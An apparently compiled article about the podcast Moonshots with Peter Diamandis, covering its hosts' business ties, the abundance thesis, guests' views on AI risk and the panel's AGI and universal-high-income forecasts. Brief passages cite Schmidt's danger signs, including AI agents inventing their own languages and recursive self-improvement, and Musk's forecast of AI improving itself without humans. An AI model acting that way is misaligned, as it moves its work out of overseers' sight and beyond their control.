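# Moonshots with Peter Diamandis: a podcast on AGI and abundance

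## The programme, its hosts and its money

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is a technology podcast about the future of artificial intelligence, robotics, energy, medicine and space flight. Its host, the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, launched it in October 2022 as a series of interviews. By 2026 it was mostly a panel discussion of the latest AI news, usually more than two hours long. Diamandis argues that technology makes once-scarce goods and services cheap and available to nearly everyone. He calls this abundance, and he and his regular co-hosts expect AI to bring it soon.

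Some terms come up in almost every episode. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though speakers on the programme differ on how strictly they define it, which affects the dates they predict. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or, in some uses of the term, than all people together. The singularity is a period when self-improving AI drives change so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Existential risk is the risk that humanity perishes or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

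### Diamandis and his organisations

Diamandis was born in New York in 1961, studied at MIT and took a medical degree at Harvard, where he ran a small rocket company in his final year. He is best known for the XPRIZE Foundation, which he set up in 1994. It runs contests that pay whoever first reaches a stated goal. In 1996 he announced the first prize, $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people, before he had the money or any teams. He received 150 rejections, according to *Moonshots EP 175* (2025), a summary of a live episode, before the entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari agreed to fund it. SpaceShipOne won the prize in 2004 by flying to space twice within two weeks.

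After discussing the prize at that live event, he described a set of "mindsets": having a purpose, aiming for ten-fold gains rather than ten per cent, treating nothing as truly scarce, and staying alive until the medical breakthroughs arrive. Much of what he has built since 2004 teaches or sells some version of this. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It offers courses on fast-moving technologies but is not a university. In 2012 he and the writer Steven Kotler published the book *Abundance*. Abundance360, a yearly summit for entrepreneurs, executives and government leaders, followed in 2013. He also sends out Metatrends, a weekly newsletter on technology trends.

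### From interviews to a panel

The podcast was first called *Moonshots and Mindsets with Peter Diamandis* (PHD Ventures, 2022). The publisher's name contains the host's initials. The trailer gave the launch date as 6 October 2022, but the episode list in PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* dates two of the opening episodes to 5 October. In one, Diamandis described taking Stephen Hawking on a weightless flight. In the other, he interviewed Sian Proctor, the first black woman to pilot a spacecraft. Episodes with the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt followed within about two weeks. The show notes dropped "Mindsets" from the name around the end of September 2023.

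AI was one of many subjects in the early interviews, which also covered ageing, Bitcoin, sleep, lab-grown meat and how to write a bestseller. Adding a second regular speaker, Salim Ismail, changed the format. He first appeared in November 2022, on episode 11, to talk about Twitter and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. By February 2024 he and Diamandis were recording regular news episodes. One that month covered the first Neuralink brain implant, and another covered Sam Altman's search for $7 trillion and Google's Gemini model.

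Ismail was the founding executive director of Singularity University and once sold a company to Google. His main idea is the "exponential organization", a firm that uses fast-improving technology to reach about ten times the growth or impact of an ordinary one. He says such a firm needs a "massive transformative purpose" and learns by constant experiment. He and Diamandis wrote a book on the subject, *Exponential Organizations 2.0*. Four consecutive episodes in May and June 2023 also promoted the book, and each included an invitation to the launch. In a September 2023 episode, the two discussed whether a handful of people using AI could build the next billion-dollar company.

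Dave Blundin is the founder of Link Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs AI teams from MIT and Harvard. He was on the programme by 30 May 2025, when he interviewed Diamandis in front of an audience at Link Ventures. He brings the view of an investor who funds founders very early. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist who founded a firm called Reified, was on the panel by early 2026, when the podcast's feed lists him on episode 226. He and Cameron Freer proposed in a 2013 physics paper that intelligent behaviour can emerge when a system acts to keep as many future options open as it can. The regulars are called "the mates" on air.

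Emad Mostaque often joins them. He founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and now runs another company, Intelligent Internet. He writes about what economies, law and government might look like after AI. He first appeared as a guest in December 2022, before the earliest confirmed appearance of either Blundin or Wissner-Gross.

The programme releases episodes about twice as often as it did in 2023, and the episodes are longer. It released a little over one numbered episode a week between episode 36, on 6 April 2023, and episode 85, on 9 February 2024, and about two a week between episode 241, on 24 March 2026, and episode 291, on 17 September 2026. Ismail's news episodes of February 2024 lasted a little over an hour. The seven episodes released from 2 to 17 September 2026 averaged about two hours each, which amounts to about six hours of listening a week.

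### What the show notes advertise

The episode notes in podcast apps give the clearest evidence of where the programme's money comes from. In the first two years they mostly advertised consumer health products, including the glucose tracker Levels, Eight Sleep's mattress cover, Seed's probiotics and, for a few weeks, macadamia nuts. From early 2023 the notes regularly included the assurance "I only endorse products and services I personally use." By April 2026 the advertising had shifted towards AI, following the programme's subject matter. That month's notes, published by PHD Ventures, link to an investment fund, a software company called Blitzy and a health company called Fountain Life. The notes from August and September 2026 add Google.

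The fund belongs to Diamandis and Blundin jointly. The notes include the line "Apply to Dave's and my new fund" above a link to Link Ventures. The host is therefore in business with one of his three regular co-hosts, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. The link last appears on 5 September 2026. Ismail was also working as an investor by then, and the August and September notes list him as a general partner at Exponential Venture Capital.

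Blitzy sells a system that writes software for large companies with little human help. Blitzy (2024) listed Link Ventures first among its backers when it announced its initial $4.4 million in funding. In May 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and named Link Ventures among the existing investors taking part. Link Ventures, Blundin's firm, therefore owns part of a company that the programme advertises in almost every episode. The notes identify Blundin as founder of Link Ventures and, a few lines further down, include an invitation to book a Blitzy demonstration, but they don't mention the connection. The hosts may well mention it aloud in the advertisement.

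Diamandis co-founded Fountain Life and is its executive chairman. The company offers diagnostic scans and memberships meant to "add healthy decades to your life". From October 2023 the show notes listed it among "our sponsors", beneath the assurance about products he personally uses. That assurance doesn't mention his ownership, which would matter to a listener deciding whether to book a scan.

By April 2026 the heading over these links had become "My companies", which made Diamandis's connection to Fountain Life clearer. At the end of August the same heading also covered an advertisement for Google, which is not his company, so the heading is not enough to show that he personally owns a share of Blitzy. On 5 September it changed again, to "This episode is brought to you by", which is accurate for Google but presents Fountain Life, the host's own company, as an outside sponsor.

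Google, by contrast, has no visible stake in the programme and pays openly to promote a guide to generative media for start-ups. But the panel also compares Google's models with those of other companies and reports each week on Google's race with OpenAI and Anthropic.

There are also guests in whose companies Diamandis has had a part:

- Lou Reese, executive chairman of the vaccine company Vaxxinity, was the guest on 5 January 2023. Diamandis had co-founded the company with Reese and Mei Mei Hu in 2020, when it was called COVAXX. The notes give Reese's position and leave out Diamandis's.
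- Naveen Jain, founder of the gut-health company Viome, appeared on 26 September 2024 in an episode that Viome sponsored. Here the notes show both facts. Jain has also served on the XPRIZE board.
- Ben Lamm runs Colossal, which works on bringing back extinct species, and was a guest in July 2023. Diamandis is one of the company's executive advisers.

The summit supplies the podcast with episodes. Conversations with Sal Khan, Palmer Luckey, Michael Saylor and Musk on Abundance360 stages all became episodes in 2023 and 2024. The programme for Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* (2026) lists Schmidt, Uber's chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi and OpenAI's Kevin Weil, along with a live recording of the podcast by the whole panel and Mostaque. The Schmidt and Khosrowshahi sessions came out as episodes within weeks, each with a link to the summit's website. One conversation can thus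 serve the summit's members, subscribers to Singularity University's video library and the podcast audience, and the free version advertises the event. The episode notes disclose this tie by giving the filming location and, in earlier years, calling Abundance360 "my executive summit".

Nearly all of these businesses do better if listeners believe that AI is advancing fast and will turn out well. A venture fund needs investors and founders who believe this. Fountain Life benefits from the claim that great medical advances are close, because it gives healthy people a reason to pay for scans now, so that they don't die just before the cures arrive. These interests give the panel a motive for bias, which matters when weighing its forecasts.

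It is weaker evidence that the money has changed what anyone says. Diamandis published *Abundance* ten years before the podcast began and twelve before Blitzy announced its first backers, so the belief came first and the investments look like a consequence of it. He has also given long episodes to guests with grave worries about AI, such as Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, in June 2023. He hardly conceals that he has a position, and speaks of his companies, his summit and his fund. I guess most investors would admit that the more likely problem is that a belief becomes harder to revise once a person has put money behind it and invited the audience to do the same. Showing actual bias would require comparing transcripts, for instance of how the panel handles a bad week for Google and a bad week for a lab that doesn't advertise.

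### The Musk interview

Diamandis and Blundin flew to Tesla's factory in Austin for a long conversation with Elon Musk, released on 6 January 2026. The Singju Post (2026) published the transcript. Musk had already appeared at least three times in 2024. He has also served as a trustee of Diamandis's foundation, XPRIZE, and is one of its largest donors, having paid for its $100 million prize for removing carbon from the air.

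Diamandis told Musk that he wanted to give listeners "a dose of optimism", citing a Pew survey in which 45 per cent of Americans said they would rather live in the past and 14 per cent in the future. Musk was optimistic up to a point, forecasting "universal high income", his phrase for a future in which AI and robots make things so cheap that everyone can have what they want.

Just after Musk describes Tesla's next computing cluster, the interview breaks for an advertisement. Diamandis says that he and a research team study "meta trends" every week, and that their newsletter lets readers "see the future 10 years ahead of anybody else". The conversation then resumes with solar power. The advertisement is ordinary for a podcast and clearly recognisable, but it sells predictions, which also make up most of the interview, so a listener impressed by Musk's forecasts is being sold more forecasts.

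At the start of the session, Musk's own chatbot, Grok, was shown a photograph of Diamandis and told to roast him. It described him as smiling as if he had found "a new way to monetize hope".

### Moonshots LIVE

In 2026 the programme added its own event, Moonshots LIVE, set for 25 September in downtown Los Angeles, with 1,500 seats, a day of teaching by the panel and two XPRIZE finals on stage. Moonshots promised $5.5 million in prizes in its invitation. The Future Vision XPRIZE was for three-minute films of a future worth living in, on the theory that hopeful stories help bring about hopeful futures. The winner would get $100,000 in cash and a $2.5 million grant to make the full film. The Build with Gemini XPRIZE offered $2 million to people who could build a working AI business in 90 days. The invitation lists the film prize as more than $3.5 million in one place and more than $3.1 million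 in another, and the itemised awards add up to the lower figure.

Google, which makes the Gemini family of AI models, was a partner in the event. Logan Kilpatrick, one of its product leads, was a judge of the Gemini-branded contest, and Mira Lane, another Google executive, was a judge of the films.

Cathie Wood, who runs ARK Invest, which invests in technologies such as self-driving cars, had even more roles. She had been a guest in July 2024, when the notes linked to one of ARK's funds, and again in early 2026, when they linked to its annual report on big ideas. For Moonshots LIVE she was a financial backer and a judge of the Gemini prize, and ARK was a partner. Other backers included Marc Benioff of Salesforce, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and Srinivasan, all former guests. The invitation lists all these roles on the same page, so the overlap is fully disclosed, and it doesn't indicate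 that Wood or ARK held a stake in any finalist. According to the invitation, Diamandis would host the day and judge neither prize.

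## 2022 to 2025: the case for abundance and the guests who warned of danger

Diamandis and Kotler published *We Are as Gods*, a sequel to *Abundance*, in April 2026. In it, they treat the fourteen years since the first book as evidence that they were right.

Diamandis and Kotler start from what they call exponential technology, which keeps doubling in performance while its price falls. Their standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals while the chip cost the same. (They give the interval as eighteen months on one page and a year on the next.) Once people can turn something into computer code, whether a photograph or a genome, it gets better and cheaper along with the chips. Progress speeds up again when several such technologies combine, which they call convergence.

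The second step in the argument is that these technologies make whatever they touch cheap. In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, a summary of the new book, Kotler and Diamandis estimate that an average 2010 smartphone held over a million dollars' worth of 1980s equipment. They then turn to the historical record, writing that more than a billion people gained electricity and over two billion gained safe drinking water in the past two decades. Finally, they argue that AI does for thinking what chips did for calculation. Expertise that used to take decades to acquire is, in their view, becoming available on demand, and one person will be able to do what once took a team. They apply the same reasoning to robots and physical work.

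The new book's main example is PRIMA, a retinal implant from a company called Science Corporation. The two-millimetre chip does the work of light-sensing cells destroyed by macular degeneration. In a European trial, 32 people went from 20/450 vision to an average of 20/160, slightly better than the American threshold for legal blindness. This is a good result, and it did need several technologies to mature at once. But the book introduces the implant as a remedy for a disease that affects over 170 million people, and a page later puts the number of people the disease will have blinded by 2040 at under three million.

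They stretch their 2012 forecasts in a similar way. They had predicted safer, cleaner and cheaper transport, and as proof that it has arrived they cite more than thirty self-driving car companies and internet videos of humanoid robots folding clothes. Neither shows that a journey costs less. Zipline, a drone company that makes thousands of deliveries a day, many of them medicines, is much better evidence.

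### How well the argument holds

The broad historical claims are sound, but some of the numbers are not. On the podcast in 2023, Diamandis said that a century ago half of all children died before the age of five, and that the figure is now below 5 per cent. Long-run estimates put the worldwide figure for the 1920s nearer a third, which still means a very large fall. According to the new book's summary, over 200 million people escaped extreme poverty in twenty years. That looks too low, since World Bank estimates imply a drop of several hundred million. The summary also claims that in 2025 5.5 billion people were online and over seven billion owned a smartphone. Both figures could be right only if well over a billion smartphone owners never went online, so the larger one probably counts subscriptions.

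A more basic objection is that exponential trends stop. In MaRS's *Infinity quest*, an interview before a Toronto audience, the astrophysicist Adam Becker argued that Moore's law was a business decision by the chip industry, not a law of nature, and that atoms set a limit to it. He also called superintelligent AI a "fairytale", which looks less plausible now. Diamandis and Kotler reply that growth in computing power has sped up, from doubling every year to growing tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022. They don't say exactly what grew. If they mean the total computing that goes into AI, some of the growth came from companies spending more money, which doesn't make anything cheaper.

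I don't think a good record tells us much about a new kind of danger. Child mortality fell throughout the Cold War, but that gave nobody any idea how likely a nuclear war was. Averages over past decades only include the risks that people lived through. The case for abundance includes a catalogue of modern miracles, sorted into Old Testament categories. It lists predictive policing under "judgment" and autonomous weapons that pick targets at machine speed under both judgment and victory in battle, though others would consider these technologies worrying.

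Diamandis and Kotler attribute public fear mainly to biology and the media. They write that evolution made the brain give too much weight to threats, and that news companies profit from this. They cite a study of over a hundred thousand posts from the website Upworthy, in which each negative word in a headline raised the click rate by 2 to 3 per cent. In *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic* (2026), an episode of The James Altucher Show, Diamandis predicts a "pandemic of fear". Biology and the media may well explain why people are gloomy about things that are going well, but that doesn't show whether any particular fear is justified. Diamandis and Kotler say the brain gives threats too much weight because missing a danger could mean death, while missing a pleasure did little harm. This is awkward for their argument, because people who worry about human extinction reason in the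 same way.

*We Are as Gods* does acknowledge that things could go very badly. Its page on Kotler's website includes the line "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction." The book's summary lists polarisation, carbon emissions and unemployment as side effects of abundance, and warns that abundance will collapse unless people learn to cooperate globally. Its model is the cooperation during the Covid pandemic, when scientists shared data across borders and developed vaccines faster than ever before, though it concedes that this cooperation vanished as quickly as it came. Diamandis and Kotler hope that neuroscience can make cooperation trainable, but it's hard to see how this would restrain a company or a government that gains by going faster. Personal change runs through the book, which Kirkus Reviews called "a self-help manifesto for an AI-shaped future".

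Cheap goods don't guarantee fair access either. Kotler and Diamandis value a current smartphone at about $7.1 million by their method and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, if access to capabilities counts as wealth. But people can't use the 1980s value of a phone's camera to pay rent. Land in a pleasant city stays scarce however cheap computing gets, and its price may rise as people spend on housing what they save elsewhere. Status also stays scarce because not everyone can be near the top. The summary covers neither land nor status, and describes "discernment", meaning judgement about what matters, as the scarce resource of the future. On Altucher's show, Diamandis suggested that the real divide will be between creators and consumers, not between rich and poor, and that mindset will decide who does well. This is advice for individuals and doesn't address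 who owns the machines, a gap that Musk's "universal high income" would have to fill.

### Mostaque, Gawdat and the arms race

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Within weeks, Diamandis gave the idea of a pause a hearing on Moonshots. *Stability AI Founder* (2023), released on 6 April as episode 36, was a 70-minute conversation with Emad Mostaque on Twitter's live audio service. Its title called a halt to training "hyper-critical" for security, but the programme's choice of title isn't evidence of what Mostaque argued. The description is more cautious, asking whether AI development should slow down, how to stop people abusing AI, and whether economies are competing over it.

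Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google's experimental division, appeared on episode 51 in June. According to *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call*, a machine-written summary, he began by arguing that AI systems absorb their values from decades of online posts rather than having them written in by programmers. He compared AI to the infant Superman, whose powers could have served good or evil and whose character depended on the couple who raised him. In this comparison, humanity is now the parent, and its behaviour shapes AI's character.

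Gawdat divided AI's development into three phases. He thought that AI weaker than people is a useful tool, and that superintelligent AI will probably be benevolent. The dangerous time comes in between, when powerful systems still do what people tell them and some of those people are greedy. He saw AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. No company can easily stop, because each does better by carrying on whatever its rivals do, although all might be safer if they stopped together. He reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had answered the pause letter with "I can't." Gawdat expected AI to disrupt jobs, social life and democracy, and to concentrate power, within two or three years. He thought the existential risk was real but its probability unknowable.

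Putting misuse first is reasonable because misuse requires only a capable tool and someone with a motive. The benevolence claim is much weaker. Gawdat argued that more intelligent creatures show more respect for other life, but humans are the most intelligent animals and have wiped out many species. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his Superman comparison, because if AI learns its values from people, intelligence alone won't make it kind. An interviewer could have pressed him hard on this, and the summary suggests that Diamandis's optimism may have softened the questioning.

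Gawdat returned within five weeks for *Solving The Sadness Epidemic w/ Mo Gawdat* (2023), which was mostly about happiness but opened with a chapter on whether AI is a benefit or a threat. In February 2025 he debated the bright and dark sides of AGI with Salim Ismail. According to the summary *Moonshots EP 153* (2025), he argued that AGI had in effect arrived, partly because OpenAI's o3 model had scored well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. He also described intelligence as a neutral form of energy, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that more intelligence brings more respect for life.

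Outside the programme, Gawdat was more pessimistic about the near future. In August 2025 he gave an interview to another podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. The episode's title, as reproduced by The Singju Post, refers to fifteen years of "hell" before "heaven". In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Mo Gawdat Discusses*, he said that AI could push the costs of energy and production towards zero, so that everyone could have everything, but that this is "not, unfortunately, the way capitalism works". This may be the most damaging objection any guest has made to abundance, because it applies even if Diamandis is right about all the technology. Gawdat nevertheless endorsed *We Are as Gods*, thanking its authors for "reason for optimism".

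### An argument with a chatbot

In September 2023 Diamandis devoted episode 62 to a debate with "Nigel", a chatbot that his chief AI officer, Steve Brown, had built from pessimistic news sources. According to the machine-written summary *1 on 1 With a Doomsday AI*, Nigel called AI "another way for the powerful to control and manipulate us" and superintelligence "a recipe for disaster". Asked for a policy, it proposed regulation, transparency, ethical guidelines and spending on education, then expressed doubt that any would work. Diamandis countered with the falls in child mortality and poverty. Nigel dismissed the statistics as incomplete, though its tone softened a little towards the end. Diamandis then told listeners he thought he had turned the conversation by agreeing with the other side first and then redirecting.

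A debate like this can show which worries appear often in the news and how Diamandis answers them. It can also show whether a chatbot gives way under friendly pressure, though chatbots often agree with whoever is talking to them. It can't test whether the worries are justified. The material Diamandis's team chose for Nigel contained fears from headlines rather than researchers' arguments. A human specialist could have replied that child mortality has no bearing on whether engineers can control a system cleverer than they are.

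### Who should hold powerful AI

Eric Schmidt has been a regular guest since the programme's first month. In April 2024, according to *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes* (2024), he named signs that AI had become dangerous, including recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI), advanced mathematical ability, and agents inventing their own languages. Thresholds like these are useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what to do when a system crosses one. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, an interview on another programme, Schmidt admitted that the book he was discussing proposed only one solution, which was to get people other than computer scientists into a room. He recalled that historians, economists and social scientists had worked with physicists on nuclear deterrence in the 1950s, and wanted the same effort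 for AI "before something bad happens".

Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 Schmidt and his co-authors had proposed a more definite plan, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A state would hold back from pursuing superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The weakness of the analogy is that rivals can see a missile launch but may not see a breakthrough inside a data centre. Schmidt returned to the podcast that July and, in *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), told Diamandis and Dave Blundin that AI was underhyped and that America needed 92 more gigawatts of power for it.

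Diamandis and Schmidt are old friends, which probably affects how hard they press each other. In a 2026 transcript in The Singju Post, Diamandis recalled that at their first lunch Schmidt agreed to give Diamandis's non-profit $2.5 million before the conversation had properly begun. Schmidt, too, endorsed *We Are as Gods*.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, appeared in December 2025. According to the summary *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he rejected the idea of a race to AGI because technology spreads everywhere at once and nobody wins outright. Moonshots' *Mustafa Suleyman* (2025) lists a chapter of about nine minutes on alignment and containment, which means limiting what a system can do and who can get hold of it, whatever its aims. Suleyman had set out his views more fully elsewhere. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) said the most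 important question was what kind of AI the world wants. In an opinion piece, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he opposed systems that act without limits. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that publishing every new frontier model for anyone to use would give small groups, perhaps even individuals, "state-like powers". He said he meant future models, not those of the time.

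His two positions are in tension. If powerful technology always spreads, containing it will be extremely difficult, and Suleyman is also building it.

Guillaume Verdon, the guest on episode 102 in May 2024, wants AI to spread. He is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. Under the name "Beff Jezos" he also helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Fortune (2023) summarised the movement's belief as being that the only ethical course is to pursue progress almost regardless of the consequences. Followers oppose restraint because they want civilisation to grow, using more energy and more intelligence, and they see delay as a moral harm. Adams and Hoffman (2024), in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, introduced him as thinking that AI "doomers" are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. Reason's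 *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) covers decentralisation and a "Second Amendment for AI", the idea that ordinary people should hold powerful AI, by analogy with the American right to bear arms, so that governments and big companies can't monopolise it.

According to *Forget Everything You Believed About Computing* (2024), Diamandis and Verdon discussed this philosophy and Extropic's plan to run AI directly on the physics of electrons, which would use far less energy. The programme hardly presented the subject neutrally. It opened with clips, played before Diamandis introduced his guest. Diamandis's *moonshots ep102 guillaume verdon computing transcript* (2024) does not name the speakers, one of whom complains of "a lot of dystopian thinking" and urges people to embrace progress, abundance and growth.

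Suleyman and Verdon both fear the abuse of power, but Suleyman worries about small groups getting it and Verdon about large institutions keeping it. Who is right depends largely on whether advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders. Giving it to everyone would be reckless if one person could use it to start a pandemic, but monopoly is the greater danger if defence is easier. Neither man's general outlook settles this, and the answer may differ between biology, computer security and propaganda.

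All five of these guests have run or helped to run technology companies. None is a researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably destroy humanity unless somebody first solves a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The best-known researcher with this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. It is unclear whether anyone who holds it appears elsewhere in the programme's nearly 300 episodes.

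### Concern as a preamble

Critics of techno-optimism often complain that its advocates mention risks only to get past them. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tested this on 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, among them Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Suleyman, labelling sentences by how they dealt with technology and its dangers. In 13 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in technology's favour. The other, a manifesto by Andreessen, admitted no risks. The study covered only written work and didn't look at Diamandis or *Moonshots*.

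The pattern can't be used to tell sincere concern from token concern, because it appears in writing about safety as well as in sales talk. The 13 texts include one by Suleyman on containment and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on safety policy, which the same study scores as the most critical of faith in technology. Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing what leaders say with what they do. Still, "agree, then redirect" fairly describes the pattern, and Diamandis recommended it to his listeners as a way to win over a pessimist.

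In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a different criticism, also without examining the programme. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI are too distant and vague to check, and that talk of extinction sustains investment and attention just as well as talk of utopia. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible, an assumption that progress since then has badly weakened. The point about vagueness applies to much of the abundance argument, whose proponents rarely specify how cheap a thing must become, or for whom. It applies less to the panel's AGI forecasts, which often include a year.

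## AGI forecasts and the promise of universal high income, checked against late 2026

In February 2024 the programme discussed 2029 as the date for AGI. Ray Kurzweil, Diamandis's co-founder at Singularity University, had predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level in 2029. Diamandis and Ismail also looked at a chart from ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's firm, which appears in Ray Data Co's machine-written notes, *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech*. Forecasters had put AGI 50 years away in 2020, 34 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 8 in 2023, which moved the expected date from 2070 to 2031. If they kept overestimating the wait, AGI would arrive in 2027. An estimate that moves 39 years in three years isn't very reliable by itself, though the direction of the change has held up well.

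Ismail's more basic objection was that nobody can define intelligence, so nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to overtake ours. He argued that IQ tests cover only about two of the dozen or so facets of intelligence. In October 2025, according to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 202* (2025), he counted 14 definitions of AGI and found no agreed test for it.

### What the panel means by AGI

The panel took up the question in January 2026, in the episode *The 2026 Timeline*. Wissner-Gross said that general intelligence "arrived long ago". He paraphrased the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, across a wide range of fields. He credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with popularising the term, though researchers were using it years earlier. He complained that everyone has since made up their own meaning, and said he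 would rather argue about benchmarks.

Ismail thinks AGI will complement human intelligence and that it's a mistake to treat the two as the same. Borrowing an example from the investor Reid Hoffman, he said no human is the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant at once, but an AI could be, and it might find connections that no specialist would. Blundin, who said he worked with AI agents seven or eight hours a day, thought anyone spending much time on definitions had already missed their chance.

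A month earlier, the panel had discussed a stricter test in an episode on its "new AGI timeline". According to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 212* (2025), the episode covered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that AGI means an extraordinary ability to keep learning. A system that knew more than any professor would still fail this test if it couldn't learn a new job over several months, as a trainee does.

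These differences affect the dates. If AGI arrived long ago, a forecast of 2026 can't be wrong, but by Sutskever's test AGI could still be years away. Diamandis listed Eric Schmidt among those who expected AGI at about the same time as Musk did, then recalled being on stage with Schmidt and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li when they said it was five or six years away. In June 2026 the podcast released an episode with Kurzweil titled "Why AGI Is Close but Not Here Yet".

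The panel uses the word "singularity" just as loosely. In October 2025 all four hosts agreed that they were already living in it, according to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 201* (2025). Wissner-Gross said that it looks like a vertical wall from 1900 but feels smooth from inside. If the word means a time when nobody can predict what comes next, the forecasts should have stopped. But Musk gave Diamandis a year for AGI moments after telling him that they were in the singularity and that he didn't know what lay beyond its "event horizon".

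### Musk's dates

In an interview recorded on 22 December 2025 and released two weeks later, Musk predicted AGI in 2026. He added that he was confident AI would exceed "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) notes that he had earlier expected chatbots to become smarter than humans in 2025, which did not happen.

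Blundin called the 2030 date "way pessimistic". He argued that once AI reaches AGI, it can improve its own algorithms by a factor of a thousand or ten thousand in very little time. Musk expected roughly a tenfold improvement every year from better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets combined, which gives a factor of ten thousand over four years. That is far less than eight billion, the number of people, so the forecast must also count the many copies of an AI that can run at once. But nobody knows how to add up the intelligence of separate minds. A million copies of a competent accountant can do a lot of accounts and still be unable to prove a theorem that one good mathematician could prove, so it may be impossible to say in 2030 whether Musk was right.

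By March 2026 his forecasts were bolder. In Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), a video conversation at the Abundance Summit, he said a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden, very steep rise in AI's abilities, was already under way. He said people were dropping out of the work of building each new model, and he expected recursive self-improvement to happen without humans by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He also said the economy would be more than ten times its present size in ten years, barring a third world war, and called this a "fairly comfortable prediction". Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26 per cent a year. The world economy usually grows by around 3 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take nearly eighty years to grow tenfold.

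Musk also told the summit that progress in AI comes in S-curves. A breakthrough starts slowly, rises steeply as if it would never stop, then flattens until the next one. This description is sensible, and it is a reason to be less confident in a forecast that needs ten years of steep progress in a row.

### How universal high income is supposed to work

Universal high income rests on a simple argument about prices, which Musk set out in the The Singju Post transcript. If AI and robots increase the output of goods and services faster than governments increase the supply of money, each dollar buys more. Economists write the relation as P = MV/Y, where P is the price level, M the money supply, V the number of times a dollar changes hands in a year, and Y output. (Musk gave the ratio upside down, but his meaning was clear.)

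Suppose the money supply grows by 10 per cent, output grows by 25 per cent, and money changes hands as often as before. Prices then fall by 12 per cent (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88), and anyone whose income stays the same can buy about 14 per cent more. Musk believes that if this goes on for long enough, the result is universal high income, which Diamandis suggested renaming "universal high stuff and services".

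Diamandis then pointed out that if companies replace their workers with machines, they will make more things at a higher profit, but "someone needs to be buying it", and buyers need money. Musk responded by advising listeners not to save for retirement.

The price argument does not cover workers who lose their jobs. A worker who earned $50,000 a year might lose the job to AI and be left with $20,000 from benefits and family. After a 12 per cent fall in prices, that $20,000 buys what about $22,700 used to buy. For the worker to live as before, prices would have to fall by 60 per cent, so output would have to reach two and a half times its current level with no new money. A mortgage makes things worse, because the payments stay fixed in dollars while the income shrinks. Total spending still rises by 10 per cent in the original example, but if machines do most of the work, most of that money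 will go to their owners.

Musk's other answer was that the government could "issue people free money", as it did during the pandemic. In March he described universal high income as "basically just issuing money to people". This differs from waiting for prices to fall, but the two policies can work together. If output grew by 25 per cent, a government could expand the money supply by 25 per cent instead of 10 per cent and keep prices steady. The American money supply was about $22 trillion at the end of 2025, so the extra 15 per cent would be $3.3 trillion, or nearly $10,000 per person.

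That is a basic income rather than a high one, and it depends on a rate of growth that no large economy has sustained and on a legislature choosing to share the new money equally. Diamandis insisted that universal high income has nothing to do with taxing and redistributing, but handing out new money also redistributes, because people with cash savings lose what they would have gained from falling prices.

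"It's not like I got this all figured out," Musk said, and he asked for ideas. When Diamandis wondered how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted both, with unrest coming because so much change would frighten people. Diamandis worried most about the next three to seven years, and Blundin said that no existing system would make the transition go well. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, came on the podcast in March 2026 to discuss ways of getting one, from billionaires' philanthropy to changing how parties choose their candidates. The panel had earlier talked about covering everybody's food, water, housing, electricity and internet for $250 a month, though it would be hard to rent even a room for that in any American city.

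Musk said that saving for retirement "won't matter" in 10 or 20 years if his other predictions come true. Nearly all financial professionals say the opposite, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Wrongly trusting Musk would leave someone poor at seventy, which is much worse than having missed some holidays to save money they turned out not to need.

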